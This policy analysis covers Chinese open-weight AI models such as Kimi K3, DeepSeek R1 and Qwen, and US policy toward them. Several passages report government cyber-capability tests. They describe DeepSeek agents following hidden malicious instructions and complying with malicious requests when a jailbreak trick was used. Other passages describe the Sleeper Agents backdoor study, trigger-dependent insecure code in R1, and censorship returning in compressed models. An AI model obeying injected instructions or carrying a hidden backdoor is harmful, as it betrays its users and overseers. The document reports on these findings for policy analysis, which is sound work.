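Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, four times as many as R1. Its score of 57 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put it third or fourth in the world. Moonshot concedes in its technical report that K3 is a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

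K3 was not cheap in the way R1 had been. Taboga reports that running the whole index cost $2,437 with K3, 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times as much as with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models compared.

Its successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Franzen (2026) writes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the same index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

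The gap is wider in hacking, which worries governments most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

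That estimate does not cover K3, and it comes with a warning. The comparison models predate two closed ones, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, that made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI then tested K3 together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

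| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker likes | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

K3 finished the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded six and seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of the attacks. K3 therefore gives an adversary without access to the American models a weaker tool, but one that its developer cannot take away. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3's single success does not show that it could break into a well-run company.

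### The charge that Moonshot copied Claude

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models. China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

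Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, wrote the best-known denial from inside the company. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days, which Xia called a feat for the Guinness book of records. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 published the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia's reply is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 in June, before the Commerce Department's licence demand led Anthropic to switch it off. A company can also distil late, by fine-tuning a model it has already trained. DeepSeek took about four days to train V3's base model into R1, and although K3 is much larger, two or three weeks might be enough for such a step. Moonshot also didn't need to start with Fable 5. In February, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used fake accounts for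 more than 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models.

None of this proves the charge. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. The innovations do not disprove it, because a company can design a new architecture and still train it on the answers of another company's model. If Moonshot did this, it made some of a closed American model's abilities available for anyone to download, without any American company having to publish weights.

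### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Chinese companies are short of chips, and publishing a model's weights lets others run it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after K3's launch because it could not serve them all. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that once the weights were out, seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

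Publishing a model's weights also lets a company reach customers who would never send their data to a server in Beijing. Liang gave another reason to publish in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented people.

Beijing has its own reasons to support open models. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports open-source AI and aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2027. Free models make adopting AI cheaper for manufacturers, and factories that use them produce data about their machines and processes, data that American AI companies lack. A factory running its own copy of a model need not share this data with the developer, but Beijing is better placed than most governments to encourage sharing.

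Chinese labs may not keep releasing models this freely. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a separate agreement with companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year. Moonshot also cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Franzen still counts software security among the model's strengths, however.

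Chinese investors may also lose patience with companies that give their models away. When K3 appeared, shares in Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, fell 35 per cent, those of its rival MiniMax fell 17 per cent, and Alibaba's fell less than 1 per cent. Taboga cautions that other news also moved markets that week, but the pattern makes sense because Alibaba can give models away and still earn money from its cloud and shops. A company with little else to sell has more reason to keep its best model closed.

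### The risk to American users

Using DeepSeek's app carries different risks from running its weights. The app sends what users type to servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. Users also rely on DeepSeek to keep that data secure. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories that anyone on the internet could access.

An American company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids both problems. Although the weights cannot send data back to the developer, the software that comes with them can. The sample instructions on Hugging Face for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* include a setting that lets code from Moonshot's files run on the user's computer. A careful company would read that code before running it, or use its own.

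Other weaknesses are in the model itself, so they remain wherever it is hosted. In September 2025 CAISI published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, models working as simulated assistants encountered hidden malicious instructions, such as to send phishing emails. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow them. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, it complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI's parent department promotes American technology, which is a reason for caution, but the differences are large.

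A hidden backdoor would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant such a backdoor, but it does not show that any Chinese developer has done so.

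The security company CrowdStrike found something similar in R1 in November 2025. R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time when the request had no political content, and 27 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, rather than sabotage.

### How far retraining removes censorship

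R1 refuses many questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answers them with official slogans. Perplexity, an American search company, tried to remove this behavior through further training. Its experts listed about 300 censored topics. The company then collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers. It published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Perplexity said that on more than 1,000 test questions, the new model no longer avoided the topics and reasoned as well as before.

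Outside researchers found that this was mostly true. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues used software to search for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They found signs of Chinese censorship in the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made from Llama, so an American model had picked up the censorship from R1's examples. Perplexity's retrained version of that model answered freely, but some of the refusals came back when the researchers ran a compressed copy of it, with each weight stored less precisely to save memory.

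Many companies compress models this way to run them on cheaper machines. They would need to test the compressed copy too, and to know which subjects to ask about. Perplexity could list banned topics because Chinese censorship is well documented, but nobody has such a list for a backdoor.

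## How Washington came to promote American open models

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2 and shortly before 01.AI released Yi-34B. The order required companies training the largest models to share safety test results with the government. On open weights, it only required the Commerce Department, through its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to report on the "potential benefits, risks, and implications" of publishing them (quoted in NTIA 2024). That passage gave the removal of safeguards as an example of the risks and did not mention China.

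### NTIA's advice to monitor

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them or promoting them, and in July 2024 it chose monitoring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government to collect evidence rather than restrict publication "at this time", and to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

NTIA's full study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, describes what "countries of concern" could do with American weights. They could learn from a model's design and run it for military work without the developer seeing. Because an American company had already done the training, they could put the money they saved into products, and they would need fewer of the chips that Washington was trying to deny them. NTIA did not estimate the size of these gains. It called the added military risk "unknown" and noted that state-backed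 hackers had also used ChatGPT, a closed product.

NTIA asked the right question, since the added risk of a release is close to what this report calls a rival's added gain. But it assumed an American lead that was about to disappear, writing that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Five months later, DeepSeek's V3 overtook the best American open model in blind votes by users, according to *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open models (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

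NTIA also argued in the study that if good American models are free, other countries may not bother to build their own, and that wide use of the American models would help America set global norms for AI. Trump's officials later took up this argument. NTIA also cautioned that it is "not a given" that products built on open weights will preserve democratic values, but later advocates usually leave this out.

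### The Diffusion Rule and its exemption for open weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for exports to anywhere except 18 close US partners.

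The rule required no licence for published weights. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, and judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because there was little reason to steal a model when a better one was freely available. This exemption applied no matter who had published the better model, so each strong Chinese release could have exempted more American closed models from the licence requirement.

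The bureau expected chip controls to stop China from training comparable weights, since that would take thousands of advanced chips. DeepSeek published R1 a week later. It had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 chips, so the bureau was roughly right about the number. The threshold was a bigger problem. Training takes about six calculations for each active weight and each token of text, which for V3 gives:

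6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V3 was close to the best models in the world, but training it took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the licence requirement began. A closed American model trained as efficiently would not have needed a licence.

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Commerce Department returned to licensing closed models in June 2026, when it made its demand of Anthropic.

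### What the Action Plan changed

Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). His administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and argues that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It leaves developers to decide whether to release their models openly. Under the plan, agencies were to help start-ups and academics get computing power, encourage small businesses to adopt open models, and test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

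Little changed for American developers, because the Biden administration had not restricted their open releases either. The assumption about China changed more. NTIA had worried mainly about China taking American models, whereas the Action Plan treats China as a rival supplier. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a RAND paper (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026), points out that China's own plan also calls for open models. Both governments expect to gain influence by giving models away, although they cannot both set the standard.

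David Sacks, the former AI czar, made the argument in terms of market share. In his view, America wins if most of the world runs on American chips and models, and loses if it runs on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. But users can combine American computing with Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs some of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen through American service providers, which are paid for the computing.

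### What the hawks proposed

Three bills from these years show how differently China hawks have understood the problem.

| Bill | Would it limit American exports? | Would it limit Chinese models? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act (May 2024) | Yes, if the Commerce Department used its new powers | No | Passed a House committee, then lapsed in January 2025 |
| Senator Josh Hawley's decoupling bill (January 2025) | Yes, exports to China | Yes, imports from China | Not law |
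| No Adversarial AI Act (June 2025) | No | Yes, in federal agencies | Not law |

The ENFORCE Act was the best reasoned of the three. Export rules generally exempt published material, and nobody can recall a model after its release, so a government that waits for proof of harm will act too late. The bill would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority in advance without requiring it to restrict anything. That authority might have mattered in 2024, when American open models were still ahead, but it would do much less now that China publishes stronger ones.

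Hawley introduced his bill nine days after R1 appeared, arguing that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against America. That is a fair objection to DeepSeek's app, but not to running downloaded weights. Read literally, the bill's export ban would have ended American open releases, since people in China can download them.

The No Adversarial AI Act is much narrower. A federal council would keep a public list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not use anything on it, with exceptions for work such as research. In September 2026, Reuters found that a government website was already using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

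### Whose models people use

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Lambert and Brand found that by March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million, so Qwen gained about four times as many downloads as Llama in those six months. Across all the language models they track, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

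The gap seems to have widened since. In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face put Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million for 2026. Alibaba's number is probably not comparable with the earlier figures. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, which is about 920 million over six months at that rate. Either downloads more than tripled or Alibaba counts models that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as image generators.

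Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves millions of customers with it adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, the size range in which Qwen is strongest. Among larger models, Lambert and Brand found that two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of their size and age.

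Other measures still favour China. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months. In October 2026 the three most-used models there were Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

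Scientific papers give a different picture, because they show who is using a model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for signs that researchers had used a language model rather than just mentioned one. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 22.0 per cent used Qwen and 8.6 per cent used Llama. OpenAI's GPT models, most of them closed, led with 44.2 per cent.

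Much of Qwen's lead came from China itself. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model. Among papers with no visible link to China, only 9.2 per cent did, while 18.5 per cent used an open model from somewhere else. Researchers outside China who chose one open family therefore preferred non-Chinese ones by about two to one. Papers take months to appear, so the balance may have shifted since, but the study is a good reason not to treat Qwen's downloads as a measure of Chinese influence abroad.

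Lambert's ATOM Project is most concerned about researchers and start-ups, because they build whatever comes next. It calls for American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading chips to work on open models. The adoption figures support the claim that American open models have lost ground. Whether America loses influence as a result depends on what else users take on when they adopt a model.

### Whether values and standards travel with a model

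A model's origin affects its answers. Commerce Department testers have found that Chinese models follow Communist Party positions more closely with each new release, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, a subject well outside the usual Chinese taboos.

But these values come from training, and later training can replace them. DeepSeek's version of Llama started from American weights and acquired Chinese censorship. ChatBIT was also built on Llama, which did not make it more democratic. By contrast, Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses to meet its own standards of accuracy and neutrality. American weights therefore carry American values mainly to users who don't retrain them. That may well be most users, which gives the Action Plan's argument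 some support, but the PLA and governments with strong views of their own are the most likely to retrain them. None of this evidence shows that people who use a model adopt its political values.

The claim about standards combines technical influence with control over what others build. China's technical influence is already visible. Luong writes that training methods and model designs from Chinese laboratories "are now industry standards". But American engineers can use these methods for free, and doing so gives Beijing no say over what they build.

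"Standards" can also mean the rules that governments and international bodies adopt. War on the Rocks warns that cheap Chinese models risk "entrenching Chinese standards", and describes China's efforts to shape AI rules at the United Nations. China could pursue those efforts whether or not anyone used Qwen. A stronger case would need an example of a country that adopted Chinese rules because it had adopted Chinese models.

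Llama's history suggests that developers readily switch from one open model to another. In August 2024, 44 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Meta's models. By February 2026 the share was 11 per cent, and Qwen's was 69 per cent. On OpenRouter, Meta went from 37.4 per cent of open-model use to nothing in a year. If being the standard locked developers in, Llama should have kept far more of them. This weakens the argument that America gained lasting influence from Llama. It also weakens the fear that companies now using Qwen will be stuck with it, since a good enough American model could win them back.

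### The dispute after Kimi K3

Washington was already considering how to punish Chinese developers when Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those who copy American models through distillation and authorise sanctions on them. After K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of such copying.

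Sanctions on a developer would not remove its weights from American computers. The Commerce Department also has authority over foreign technology in American communications networks, which could at least reach the companies hosting the weights. In 2024 it used this authority to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 it targeted a whole category, Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It could similarly forbid American cloud companies to host Moonshot's models, or Chinese models in general, though individuals could still download them.

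The industry responded with an open letter on 24 July, signed by Nvidia and others. It asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training data, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It doesn't mention China, which helps explain how OpenAI could sign it after proposing in 2025 that allied countries ban some Chinese models. Anthropic, which had accused Moonshot of copying Claude, did not sign. DoorDash signed. Because it sends some internal tasks to Kimi, it also received a letter from the two House committee chairmen investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. Signatories like DoorDash have a commercial interest in cheap open models from any country, which differs somewhat from an interest in American leadership.

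By late November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a measure milder than a ban, three people told Reuters. It would make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and keeps its data with American providers.

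Customers would learn little about their risk from a notice that names only the model. The same notice would appear whether a company sends their messages to a server in China or runs retrained weights in Virginia. It might still serve its purpose, which is to embarrass companies into switching. They would then need an American model. Open ones include Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Reflection AI's Beam, but the strongest open models are still Chinese.

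The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill are also pending in Congress. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Washington has given foreign customers a new reason to prefer open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe in *Sovereign by necessity?* how businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning when Anthropic switched off its two models in June. They suggest that such countries keep open-weight models as a hedge. At present that mostly means Chinese models, so the licence demand worked against the Action Plan's aim of spreading American ones.

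### What the think tanks advise

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes banning Chinese models and compares the idea to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Those tariffs left Americans with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese carmakers came to dominate other markets. The comparison works well for third countries, where an American ban would not apply. Brookings is less convincing in saying that people who fear Chinese models offer little or no evidence, because government tests have found serious security weaknesses in those models.

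*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official drawing on research for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), starts from those tests. It argues that the government should test Chinese models quickly, publish the results, turn them into standards and only then restrict the models that fail. It says a rushed ban is "bound to fail", partly because it would look arbitrary to allies, and estimates that a proper testing operation would cost $60 million a year. Government testers examined R1 within a week of its release, but the article says that, without clear direction, the results went unpublished for months. That delay is a useful warning to the disclosure plan's supporters that labels mean little unless customers can look up how a model performed.

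Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require every model, American or Chinese, to pass the same safety tests to enter the market. This is fairer than a ban and harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. For open weights, though, the requirement could bind only companies that host or sell a model, and it might also delay American releases.

RAND's Daniels and Dohmen put more weight on supply. They recommend stronger support for American open models, adjusted export controls and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. In the CSIS paper *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of focusing on leading models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If so, restricting Chinese models in the United States would address only part of the problem, because most people choosing the cheaper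 alternative live abroad.

China may start restricting its best models before Washington settles this debate. Hsu writes that Chinese officials have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models. His commentary for the Hudson Institute, *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, urges America and its allies to build their own open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to keep releasing basic models freely, review leading ones for security and confine the most sensitive to domestic use. An American company could then publish the world's best open model again. China would gain little from it, since it would still have the models it was holding back, but Russia, Iran and North Korea might gain a great deal, as might the third countries that Washington wants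 to win over.
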